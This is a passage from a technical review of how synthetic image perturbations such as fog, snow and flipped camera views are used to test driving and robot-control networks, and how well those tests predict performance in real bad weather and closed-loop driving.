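The method has had this problem from the start. Tian and colleagues added rain and fog with Photoshop filters, and warned that the resulting images might not be exactly reproducible in reality because of the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops. They expected better image processing to make the images more realistic.

With the tolerance it settled on, *DeepTest* reported 6,339 errors in three steering networks, and its manual check found 130 false alarms among them. The check covered whether the network's steering was safe, not whether a camera could have taken the picture. Fog images given to a single network accounted for 4,112 of the errors. If that fog filter was unrealistic, most of the total could be false alarms that the manual check was not designed to find.

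One false alarm came from shifting an image by 50 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that equals a turn of about 3 degrees. If the car has turned, it should steer back, but if the camera has slipped on its mount, the car should steer as before. The two cases look the same in a single frame, so the expected response depends on what the tester means the shift to represent. For large rotations, Tian and colleagues acknowledged that they could not define the correct output automatically.

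Most later checks test whether a person can still make sense of the image. Lambertenghi and colleagues kept perturbations that preserved the meaning of the scene and gave a valid driving image. They dropped shears, rotations and reflections, which can push the road out of the frame or turn it upside down. They dropped two generative methods, one because it works only on images like those it was trained on, the other because it exaggerates textures and colours. They also dropped zoom blur because it was too slow, taking 95.6 milliseconds per frame when the faster of their two simulators allows 33.3. These exclusions left 32 perturbations.

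The 32 include black zigzag lines, false colour, and phase scrambling, which splits the picture into waves and shifts them out of step. These passed the screening because a person can still find the road in them, although no ordinary fault or weather produces zigzags across a camera image. In one simulator, false colour caused slightly more failures than synthetic snow. The screening also removed all rotations and shears, including the small ones that a slipped mount or a fast turn really produces. Legibility to a person is therefore not a reliable test of whether a real camera could produce an image.

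Lambertenghi and colleagues also used legibility to set severity. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. The top level therefore has a similar meaning for every perturbation, which most five-point scales don't offer. However, the maximum isn't based on how strong the condition gets where the system operates. The scale also excludes conditions that can occur but hide the whole scene, such as a lens completely covered with mud.

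Under the human standard in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), an input is valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the system's domain. The paper distinguishes validity from realism, noting that a digitally altered image of a dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

They then compared people with automatic judges. Five programs generated test images from handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday photographs, and 220 people classified them, two per image. The two automatic judges were *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the same images as the tested system rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error counts as a sign of an invalid input.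 The autoencoders accepted 84% of the generated images and matched the human verdict 78% of the time.

The average includes some very poor matches. The two human assessors agreed on 93 of the digit images that *DeepXplore* generated. One automatic judge rejected 65 that people had recognised as digits and accepted all 18 that people had rejected, so it was right about only 11%. The original digits all have black backgrounds, and *DeepXplore* often lightened them, which made no difference to people but made the images unfamiliar to the autoencoder. The opposite error occurred with the photographs, which are so varied that the autoencoders could rebuild almost anything, including images that people did not recognise as real objects.

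An autoencoder that checks an image's validity by its similarity to the training images may reject a real photograph of a snowy road if those images come from a place without snow. Testers add perturbations largely to cover conditions missing from the training data, so this check is likely to discard the images they most need.

Riccio and Tonella also found that the expected answer can be wrong even when the image is valid. One generator altered images of house numbers that showed a 5. People accepted 90% of the results as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The network was right not to answer "5" for the rest, so it would be wrong to count that as an error.

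In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) use language models to avoid contradictory scenes. One model describes the image in words, and another proposes changes that should not affect the correct answer, such as different weather, and rewrites the description. An image generator then draws the new scene along the edges of the old one so that objects stay in place. They give the example of a desert road covered in snow, which simple word replacement could produce but which they expect the language model to avoid.

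Paid assessors judged that more than 99.7% of the altered everyday photographs kept their original label. This is strong evidence that the objects were still recognisable, but weak evidence that a real camera could record such images, because a label can survive shadows that point in two directions or a reflection of something that isn't there. The method also alters each image separately, so it doesn't keep falling snow consistent from frame to frame. The desert example shows that a sense of plausibility can mislead. Most cars are unlikely to meet snow in a desert, but it does fall in the Gobi, so tests for a lorry in southern Mongolia should include it.

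Ghobari and colleagues reduce the work of checking thousands of images by hand with *active learning*, in which people label only the cases a program can't classify confidently. People first label some pairs of original and altered images. A classifier trains on these pairs, using 13 measures of how much the two images in each pair differ, then labels the pairs it can classify with confidence. A person labels a few of the remaining pairs, the classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats until every pair is labeled. On power-grid pictures from a company and a public set of images, the method matched the human labels for 97% of pairs on average.

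About 3.3% of the pairs it accepted were still invalid. With the failure rates from the earlier example, 1,000 accepted images would give about 19 real failures and 16 or 17 false alarms, so nearly half of the failures may be spurious even with a very accurate filter. The 13 measures also compare each image only with its own original, so they can't detect an error that appears only in the next frame or in another camera.

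A weakness of the human standard is that it can exclude images a real camera would produce. In one example from the paper, the company SmartInside AI wanted to make a South Korean picture look like a Canadian winter. Ghobari and colleagues class a white-out as invalid because not even an expert could find a fault in the equipment through it. But white-outs happen in Canada, so a camera there will deliver such pictures. The system should then report that it can't see, and a test without white-outs won't show whether it does.

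Judging images by legibility also rules out other real ones. Many LED traffic signals flicker faster than people can see, and a short exposure can catch one while it is dark. A person might reject the image of an unlit signal as a mistake, even though a car's camera can produce it. The rain survey by Tremblay and colleagues suggested that people also accept impossible images.

As a control, the tester can mix in genuine photographs of the condition, taken with the system's own camera, and count how many of them the judges reject. If the judges reject a fifth of the genuine photographs, a similar rejection rate for the altered images is only weak evidence that they are unrealistic. This control doesn't show whether judges miss physical errors, so somebody still has to compare distances, light directions and timing with the model that produced the image.

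### Whether any agent could have succeeded

A failure is also weak evidence against the policy if no policy could have done better. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that checks for this. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that repeatedly fails to deliver packages. Its policy may be at fault, or a new pallet may have blocked every route to the storage area.

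AIProbe starts from a file that lists the adjustable properties of the environment, the objects and the agent, with the permitted range of each. It divides every range into equal intervals and samples from all of them, so the tests cover the ranges evenly. It then chooses a start and a goal for each task. A search program, which can take the same actions as the agent but has no access to the agent's policy, tries sequences of actions in the simulator until it reaches the goal safely or stops without finding a safe route. When the agent fails a task, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the search found a safe route, and to the environment if it did not.

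The method removes one kind of false alarm. Finding a safe route proves that the task was feasible, but failing to find one does not prove that it was infeasible, because a search with limited depth may miss a route that exists. Sampling start states directly may also produce unreachable ones. The permitted ranges can exclude some of these if whoever writes the file thinks of the relevant constraints.

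The method has a larger gap for camera perturbations, because its search uses the simulator's states instead of images. If a tester blacks out the camera, the search still finds the same route, so AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. A fair comparison would restrict the ideal agent to the perturbed images. The tester would then check whether two different situations produce the same images but have no safe action in common.

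Fog that hides the road beyond 50 metres usually passes this test. The road behind the fog may be empty or blocked by a stationary lorry, and a car travelling slowly enough can brake safely in both cases. A camera that goes black at 100 km/h just before a bend may not pass. The road may turn left or right, no steering angle works for both, and the car can't stop before the bend. A car with only that camera and no memory of the road ahead can't be sure of avoiding a crash, so the tester should examine the car's design rather than count the crash as a failure of the policy.

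Testers need to check both whether a test is solvable and whether it is realistic, because neither implies the other. A car may stay perfectly in its lane with unrealistic zigzags drawn across its images, and a crash may be unavoidable for any car in a real white-out.

### Unrealistic probes with a purpose

Testers have good reason to use some impossible images deliberately. A realistic test measures how well a policy copes with a condition, but it often leaves the reason unclear because conditions such as fog change contrast, colour and detail at once. An artificial alteration can change only one of these. If turning the image grey makes a robot pick up the wrong block, the tester learns that the robot was relying on colour, even if it would never meet such an image in use.

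*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) used such probes on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot without training for the task. It received the positions of the arms and images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and chose where each gripper should go next. Conventional software computed the joint movements. The task was to pick up a named object from several, in eight layouts that Astra had solved with normal images.

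Astra succeeded in all eight layouts when every image was flipped top to bottom, and in six when every image was mirrored left to right. Almost no robot would meet either change, because a camera mounted upside down reverses both directions at once, and reversing only one takes a mirror or a wrong software setting. The results are still informative, because a policy with a fixed link between places in the image and movements of the arm would have kept reaching in the wrong direction. In one mirrored run, Astra first prepared the wrong arm, then noted that the other arm was beside the scissors and switched.

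Zhang and colleagues caution that a success may come from existing robustness, repeated attempts or learning during the run. Astra also received a report after each movement of how far the gripper was from its target. The experiment is also small. With eight successes in eight runs, the true failure rate could still be about 30%. If two failures fell at random among the sixteen flipped and mirrored runs, both would be in mirrored runs 23% of the time, so the results can't establish that mirroring is harder than flipping.

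The same set of tests includes faults that a real robot would meet, such as losing camera images, which a dead camera or a loose cable can cause. Astra succeeded in six of the eight layouts without the head camera and in three with only the right wrist camera. These counts are some evidence of how the robot would handle a real fault, while the counts for flipped images are evidence of how the policy works. Adding them into one robustness score would hide both kinds of information. Even the counts for missing cameras are not failure rates for the task as a whole, because Zhang and colleagues chose only layouts that Astra could already solve.

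Unrealistic tests can also bound the worst case. If a policy stays safe under every alteration in a large set, it stays safe under every realistic alteration in that set, and the tester doesn't need to know which ones are realistic. For example, the speck of dust on a camera cover discussed earlier darkens a mid-grey road by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. A proof that no change of up to two steps in any pixel affects the steering would cover that speck on that road without any simulation of dust. A failure within the set would not show that dust is dangerous, since dust might not be able to produce the harmful change. A search that finds no harmful change is weaker evidence than a proof, because a better search might find one.

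The bound applies only to alterations inside the set, and testers can easily overestimate which alterations a drastic test includes. A robot arm that stops safely when its camera is blacked out may still fail when the lens is dirty, even though a blackout seems more severe. A black image is easy to recognise as a fault, but a smear of water that moves the apparent edge of a table by 3 centimetres leaves a picture that looks usable, so the arm may carry on and put a cup down beside the table.

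## Do synthetic perturbations predict performance in real bad weather?

A perturbation may be useful even if no camera could produce it, as long as the models that handle it best also handle real bad weather best. Researchers check this by testing the same models on synthetically altered images and on photographs of real fog, snow or darkness, then correlating the two sets of scores. Almost all of this work uses models that classify or label single images, so it is only indirect evidence about driving policies.

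### What a correlation across models can show

Let x_i be the score of model i on the synthetic images, y_i its score on the real ones, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all models. The Pearson correlation is

```
r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )
```

The correlation is 1 if the points (x_i, y_i) lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Suppose four models label 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% of pixels correctly in synthetic fog, and 50%, 45%, 40% and 35% in real fog. The correlation is 1, so a developer who picks the best model in synthetic fog also gets the best one for real fog. But that model mislabels 50% of the pixels in real fog, compared with 30% in synthetic fog. If the four real scores were instead 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, synthetic and real fog would do equal harm on average, but the developer would pick the worst model for real fog.

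A correlation therefore tells a developer which model is likely to rank higher, but not how often any of them will fail. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the synthetic test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

```
P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π
```

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin, while 0.5 gives 67% and 0.9 gives 86%.

A high correlation may also have little to do with weather. Models that do better on clear images usually do better on altered images of any kind, and this alone can make scores under two unrelated conditions correlate.

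### Earlier results with image classifiers

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tried to remove this effect. They tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, under 213 conditions, and compared each model's accuracy with what its accuracy on clean images would lead one to expect:

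```
effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on clean images)
```

The function β is a trend line fitted to 78 models that had no special training for robustness. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, no matter how accurate it is.

Taori and colleagues used unaltered photographs as natural test images. One set, ImageNetV2, was collected by repeating the procedure behind the original test images. Effective robustness to the average synthetic corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For example, special training raised the average score of ResNeXt-101, a large classifier, from 49.7% to 65.6% on corrupted images, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

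Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. The table gives their correlations with ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects photographed in varied scenes) and a video test that scores a model by its worst answer among neighbouring frames.

| Synthetic corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Neighbouring video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
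| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.64 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

No corruption predicts performance on all three datasets well, and the correlation for fog is positive on some and negative on others. The correlations also depend on how the corruption is applied. For brightness, the correlation with ImageNetV2 falls from 0.56 to 0.34 if the program computes the corruption in memory instead of reading saved images. Models trained on brightness changes or blur, which are among the better predictors, gained no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

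Laugros and colleagues obtained higher correlations and found that they depend on the choice of corruptions. They divided 40 corruptions into six groups and generated thousands of random test sets from them. They scored 21 models on each set and on five natural collections, including sketches and artistic renditions. Sets of six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.668 with scores on the natural collections. Taking one corruption from each of the six groups raised this to 0.716, and taking three from each raised it to 0.748. The common corruptions reached 0.702. In sets of twelve, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when a few groups dominated.

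For ImageNetV2 alone, Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.857 for the common corruptions, whereas Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar average. The two studies used different models, but the difference in measures probably explains more of the gap. Laugros and colleagues correlated plain losses of accuracy, which still contain the trend with clean accuracy that Taori and colleagues subtracted. A correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers handled clean accuracy. Neither study used real bad weather as its natural test.

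### Segmentation models in real fog, snow and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares the effects of synthetic corruptions and real adverse conditions on semantic segmentation. It tests 26 combinations of network designs, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), all trained on the Cityscapes training images, which show ordinary weather. The real test images come from ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), which contains driving images taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night, in places similar to those in Cityscapes. The synthetic test images are the 500 Cityscapes validation images with the 15 common corruptions applied at severity 3.

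The score was the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The last column of the table applies the formula for P given above.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Chance of ordering two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

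Each model's worst score among the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did. Two other accuracy measures gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86, so the overall result does not depend on a single measure.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" for such images, but they acknowledge that the proxy fails for some conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the same group, repeats the comparison and draws a less cautious conclusion, counting even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support for replacing real images with synthetic ones.

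The separate figures do not justify that. A developer who used synthetic fog to choose the better of two models for real fog would be right only 61% of the time, and for night driving the brightness test is little better than chance. This is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. ACDC also contains real rain, but the common set has no rain corruption to compare with it.

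With 26 models, sampling error is large. A measured correlation of 0.349 is compatible with true values from about −0.04 to 0.65, and one of 0.867 with values from about 0.72 to 0.94. Many of the models share components, so the real uncertainty is larger. Snow is probably a better predictor than fog, but the correlations could change considerably with another set of models.

Agnihotri and colleagues did not correct for performance in clear weather, and their models differ widely in age and quality. If clear-weather scores had a correlation of 0.8 with both the synthetic and the ACDC scores, the part of the 0.759 that remained after removing their influence would be

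```
(0.759 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.33
```

The 0.8 figure is invented, but *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports some correlation between clean scores and scores on the worst corruption. General quality can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised the correlation for fog too.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested only severity 3, which leaves another gap. They chose it because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and they say other levels would be worth testing. Severity 3 does not correspond to a visibility in metres, so the weak result for fog has at least two possible causes. The synthetic fog may have the wrong density for the ACDC pictures, or it may be wrong at every density because it ignores distance. Repeating the test at all five levels, and with fog that thickens with distance, would help distinguish these causes.

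Using the same training set for every model makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for models trained on other data. Taori and colleagues found that only larger and more varied training data improved robustness to several natural shifts. Manufacturers' training data differ, and some include real snow. A model trained on snowy roads may do well on them but badly on synthetic snow, which would weaken the correlation. The synthetic images also come from the same camera set-up as the training images, while the ACDC images do not, so ACDC also measures how well a model adapts to a new camera.

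Finally, segmentation is an open-loop task. A misplaced kerb in the distance counts as much towards the score as one beside the front wheel if both cover the same number of pixels. Segmentation scores also do not capture a driving policy's ability to slow down or change its view.

### Why snow that looks wrong can predict well

Agnihotri and colleagues note that the synthetic snow looks quite unlike the real snow in ACDC, yet it gives the highest correlation in their study. Synthetic snow can rank models correctly as long as it exposes the same differences between them as real snow does. Both kinds put bright clutter over familiar surfaces and weaken the edges of objects. They may therefore both reduce the performance of a model that relies on fine texture, while leaving one that relies on the overall shape of a car unaffected.

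The result may also reflect a difference between two families of models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, handle corruptions significantly better than convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. If transformers also do better in real snow, for whatever reason, any synthetic alteration that favours them will predict the ranking. A developer could then use the synthetic test to choose transformers over convolutional networks, but not to choose between transformers.

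Synthetic frost, a translucent picture of ice laid over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Similarly, in *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, model rankings under lens flare and under haze that thickens with distance were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.944, even though lens flare is an optical effect and haze is weather. Pairs of corruptions of the same kind had a median correlation of only 0.659.

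A good correlation is therefore poor evidence that an image is realistic, and even realistic-looking images may not produce one. *CrowdCC* requires its synthetic rain and snow to match real photographs on two appearance statistics each. According to its documentation, this does not check whether the ranking of models carries over to real weather.

Synthetic snow can also stop predicting performance in real snow once developers train on it, because a model may learn to ignore synthetic flakes without getting any better on a snowy road. Synthetic snow is safest for choosing among models that have never trained on it.

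### Measuring the size of the loss

To learn how often a particular model fails in fog, a tester needs real foggy images, and preferably clear images of the same scenes for comparison. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five object detectors lost in real weather, but did not include a synthetic test. The detectors were trained on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of driving recordings, and tested on ACDC. The largest loss, at night, was 62.9% of the clear-weather score. DETR, the weakest of the five, kept an average of 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

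Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in conditions, but their clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, with different roads and cameras. Some of the loss might therefore also appear on a sunny day in the ACDC locations. They also report that the loss is largest for buses, although their foggy images contain only 23.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most studies report average precision, which summarises a detector's performance over many confidence thresholds. A car uses a particular threshold, and the number of pedestrians it misses depends on that threshold. A drop in average precision is therefore not a failure rate, even when it is measured in real weather. Real test sets are also small. Sakaridis and colleagues, for example, used 101 foggy photographs.

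Matched pairs are hard to obtain in real weather because the conditions can't be controlled. *FogDrive* (2026) notes that real fog comes with changes in light and traffic, that its density can't be set, and that there is usually no clear version of the scene. It therefore supplies about 660 synthetic scenes, each in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) replays simulated traffic in different weather for the same reason, and describes exact matching with real sensors as practically impossible. These pairs isolate the effect of the synthetic weather, but they can't show whether real weather has an effect of the same size.

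ACDC offers a compromise because it pairs its bad-weather photographs with clear-weather ones of roughly the same places, the "correspondences" in its name. The traffic differs, but the road, the buildings and the camera are nearly the same. Researchers could add synthetic fog to the clear photographs and compare the drop in performance with the drop on the real foggy ones. Agnihotri and colleagues added their synthetic perturbations to Cityscapes pictures instead, so their study does not provide this comparison.

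According to *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), von Bernuth and colleagues earlier reconstructed scenes in three dimensions, added snow and fog with physically based settings, and found that object detection suffered about as much as in real conditions. This supports testing with carefully modelled weather, but not with the flat overlays in the common set.

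### Driving planners

Nobody appears to have repeated Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison on driving policies. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the driverless-car developer Waymo, comes closest. It uses a planner that turns recent camera frames, the car's past motion and a route instruction into a path for the next few seconds. A second network generates video from recorded road layouts and vehicle positions, and can change the weather or the time of day. The planner can thus receive the same traffic situation as real video, as generated video, and as generated video with rain or darkness.

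Wang and colleagues measured how far the planned path strayed from the recorded one over five seconds. They also sampled ten planned paths using the real video and ten using the generated one, then tested whether the two groups differed by more than chance. If the generated video were a perfect substitute, about 95% of scenes would pass this test.

| Video given to the planner | Average path error | Scenes that pass |
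|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.755 | |
| Generated, same conditions | 0.859 | 70% |
| Generated, rain | 0.874 | 69% |
| Generated, night | 0.876 | 68% |

Replacing real video with generated video raised the error by 0.105, and adding rain to the generated video raised it by another 0.014. Most of the extra error on generated rainy video therefore comes from the generator. A tester who compared real dry video with generated rainy video would wrongly attribute the whole increase to rain. The video is also only 128 pixels square, which is too coarse to show most drops on a lens.

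The small effect of rain might mean that the planner handles rain well, or that the generated rain is too easy. Wang and colleagues did not compare the generated rain with real rain in the same scenes. They also assume that correct driving depends on the traffic layout and hardly at all on the weather, so a planner that sensibly slows down in the rain gets a worse score.

Any ranking of planners would depend on the measure used. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a method that adjusts planners while they run, using synthetic fog, snow and brightness changes at severity 5. In fog, averaged over six planners, the method recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. Under brightness changes, the figures were 24.7% for path accuracy and 32.2% for collisions. A synthetic test could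 therefore rank planners correctly by path error and still lead to the wrong choice of planner for avoiding collisions.

Waymo's recordings include some real rain, so researchers could do a first check without matched scenes by comparing a planner's average error in generated rain with its average error in real rain, after adjusting for differences in traffic. Repeating this with twenty or more planners, and counting collisions as well as path errors, would show whether driving agents rank the same in generated rain as in real rain.

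## Closed-loop tests of driving systems and game-playing agents

In the tests with generated rain, Waymo's planner received views only from places the recorded car had reached. Closed-loop tests remove that limit. They mostly take place in simulators, because a real car may crash if it fails the test.

### How errors add up or cancel out

Take a car that makes 30 steering decisions a second, and let y be its distance from the middle of the lane. Each decision removes a share k of this distance, and the perturbation adds an error e:

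```
y(next) = (1 − k) · y + e
```

If k = 0.1 and every error is 1 centimetre to the left, the car settles 10 centimetres left of the middle, where the correction balances the error. If the 1-centimetre errors are randomly to the left or right, they partly cancel, and the car is typically about 2 centimetres from the middle.

Fog can also weaken the correction, because faint lane markings make it harder for the network to detect when the car is off centre. If k falls to 0.01, the same steady error pushes the car towards a point 100 centimetres from the middle of the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane touches the marking when it is 85 centimetres off centre, which happens after about six seconds.

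An open-loop test on images from the middle of the lane can't distinguish these two cases, because y is zero there and the command is off by 1 centimetre whether k is 0.1 or 0.01. Recordings of careful human drivers consist mostly of such images. A policy trained to copy those drivers has also seen few examples of recovery, and *LaWanle* (2026) notes that its errors compound once it leaves the states the drivers visited.

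A run can also be too short to reveal a failure. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving policies in unfamiliar conditions, limits each closed-loop run to 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or 6.7 seconds. With k = 0.01 and a steady error of 0.9 centimetres, the car in the example would not touch the marking until 9.6 seconds, so it would pass. A strength of the study is that every model drives the same routes with the same random seeds, so the tester can compare models run by run, and all of them face the same difficult bends.

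### Thirty-two perturbations in two simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the broadest closed-loop comparison of image perturbations for driving. They applied the 32 perturbations that had passed their screening, each at five severities, to two networks. They tested SegFormer, which labels every pixel of a street scene, in open loop on computer-generated images. The second network, a version of DAVE-2 that controls the throttle as well as the steering, drove ten roads at each severity in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, which gives 50 runs per perturbation in each simulator. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

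The table gives some of the results, averaged over the five severity levels. Overlap measures how closely the predicted regions match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Perturbation | Segmentation overlap | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
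| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Synthetic snow barely affected segmentation, but in Udacity the car left its lane in 35 of 50 runs. Impulse noise ruined the segmentation but hardly disturbed the driving. Across the 31 alterations with results for both networks, segmentation overlap and driving success in Udacity have a correlation of only about 0.1, so a developer who used the segmentation scores to find the most dangerous conditions for this car would do little better than chance.

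Comparing SegFormer with DAVE-2 doesn't show how much the closed loop contributed, because the two networks differ in design, training and task, and they received different images. Snow might affect a network that steers more than one that labels pixels even if both were tested on recorded images.

The success rates also correlate only weakly between the two simulators (about 0.35 over all 33 alterations, counting increased and reduced colour saturation separately), although the driving network has the same design in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the cars' physics explains the difference. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car computes the car's position directly from the commands and its current movement. Their study can't confirm this, because they trained a separate network in each simulator on that simulator's own images, so the difference may lie in what each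 network learned. A success rate from one simulator is therefore a result for that particular combination of network, scenery and car.

Judging by the driving times, one cause of failure may be that the car speeds up when its images deteriorate, which a test of steering angles would miss. With Poisson noise, a kind of shot noise, the car in Udacity completed all 50 runs, but it took 50 seconds on average instead of 97, so it drove about twice as fast on the same roads. It averaged 33 seconds in the 15 runs it completed in snow, though these may have been the easier roads. The times need checking against the raw logs because two averages for other perturbations exceed the 200-second limit for a successful run.

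### The same network on recorded images and on the road

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested steering networks both on fixed sets of images and in a simulator where the networks drove. Large prediction errors on the fixed images always led to severe safety violations in the simulator, but testing on the fixed images missed many of the violations that occurred in the simulator.

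The group's earlier paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), compares open-loop and closed-loop tests in 50 randomly generated scenarios, some with simulated rain, snow or fog. In each scenario the network passes the open-loop test if its average steering error is below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stays within about one metre of the lane's centre.

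An average error doesn't show whether the individual errors cancel out. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles might be travelling at 20 metres per second. If its front wheels point 1 degree too far left, which is well inside the 2.5-degree limit, the car moves about 1.3 metres sideways in the first second. If the same error changed direction at every frame, the car would hardly leave its line. Open-loop tests are useful for rejecting a bad network with little effort, but a good open-loop score is weak evidence that a network is safe.

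Newer driving models show a similar pattern. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports open-loop and closed-loop scores for eight of them. The open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. The closed-loop score comes from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, and is higher when the car completes more of its route and commits fewer infractions.

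| Model | Open-loop path error | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.71 m | 50.1 |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.8 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 59.9 |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 18.1 |

The worst model in open loop is also the worst in closed loop, but TCP-traj drives better than UniAD although its path error in open loop is more than twice as large. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) also found a partial relation for models that process images and language. The rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.66 for basic tasks that link words to parts of the scene and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

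A test of damaged images in *Bridging Past and Future* shows how well a planner can score in open-loop tests even without usable images. BridgeAD's planned paths had a collision rate of 0.09% with normal images from the nuScenes recordings and only 1.83% with blank ones. A car that was actually driving blind would collide more often than that. As *LaWanle* points out, a model can score well on these recordings by extrapolating the car's current motion, and every new prediction starts from the recorded car's sensible position, whatever the model planned before.

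According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the controller in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive overrides the model and steers towards the next point on the route. If a tester adds fog to the camera images, the car may stay on its route because of this controller, which doesn't use the images. Before concluding that a network is robust, the tester should replace its output with a fixed command and check that the car then fails.

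None of these comparisons alters the camera images in both kinds of test. To measure how much the closed loop adds to a perturbation's effect, a tester would record the images from a clean run, perturb the recording, and compare the network's errors on it with the same network's errors in a second run, where it drives under the same perturbation.

### When the perturbation delays the image

The simulated car may keep moving while the computer alters an image. Lambertenghi and colleagues timed each perturbation on a laptop processor, using images of 240 by 320 pixels. Most took less than 10 milliseconds, but the zoom blur they rejected took 95.6 milliseconds, almost three times the 33.3 milliseconds between Donkey Car's frames.

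During a delay of 95.6 milliseconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 1.9 metres, and if it is turning at 0.5 radians per second, its heading changes by almost 3 degrees. The network's steering is therefore based on a position the car has already left. The network also makes about 10 decisions a second instead of 30. If the car crashes, the tester can't tell whether the blur or the delay caused it.

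The effect depends on how quickly the policy corrects its position. In a simplified model, the policy reduces the distance y at a rate of K per second, using an image that is τ seconds old:

```
change in y per second = −K · y(τ seconds ago)

K · τ below 0.37         the car returns to the middle without overshooting
K · τ from 0.37 to 1.57  the car overshoots, but the swings die out
K · τ above 1.57         the swings grow
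```

With K = 5 and a delay of 95.6 milliseconds, the product of the two is 0.48, so the car weaves a little before it settles. If the rest of the system adds a quarter of a second, the product rises to 1.73 and the swings grow until the car leaves the road. The time spent computing the blur would then make a stable car unstable, even if the blur itself did no harm. A real car tolerates less delay than this model implies, because steering changes its heading first and its position only later.

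If the simulator can pause until the altered image is ready, the perturbation adds no delay from the agent's perspective. Even the physically based rain renderer, which takes about two minutes per image, would then be usable, though the test would run slowly. A real vehicle can't pause, so the perturbation has to be fast. In either case, a run with clean images and the same delay is a useful control. Delay is also a realistic fault, for example on an overloaded computer, but a tester who wants to study it should vary it deliberately and report it separately.

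### Better driving after training on perturbed images

Lambertenghi and colleagues also trained their driving network further on perturbed images, then tested it on roads it had not driven before, using the Udacity simulator's built-in weather.

| Simulated condition | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |

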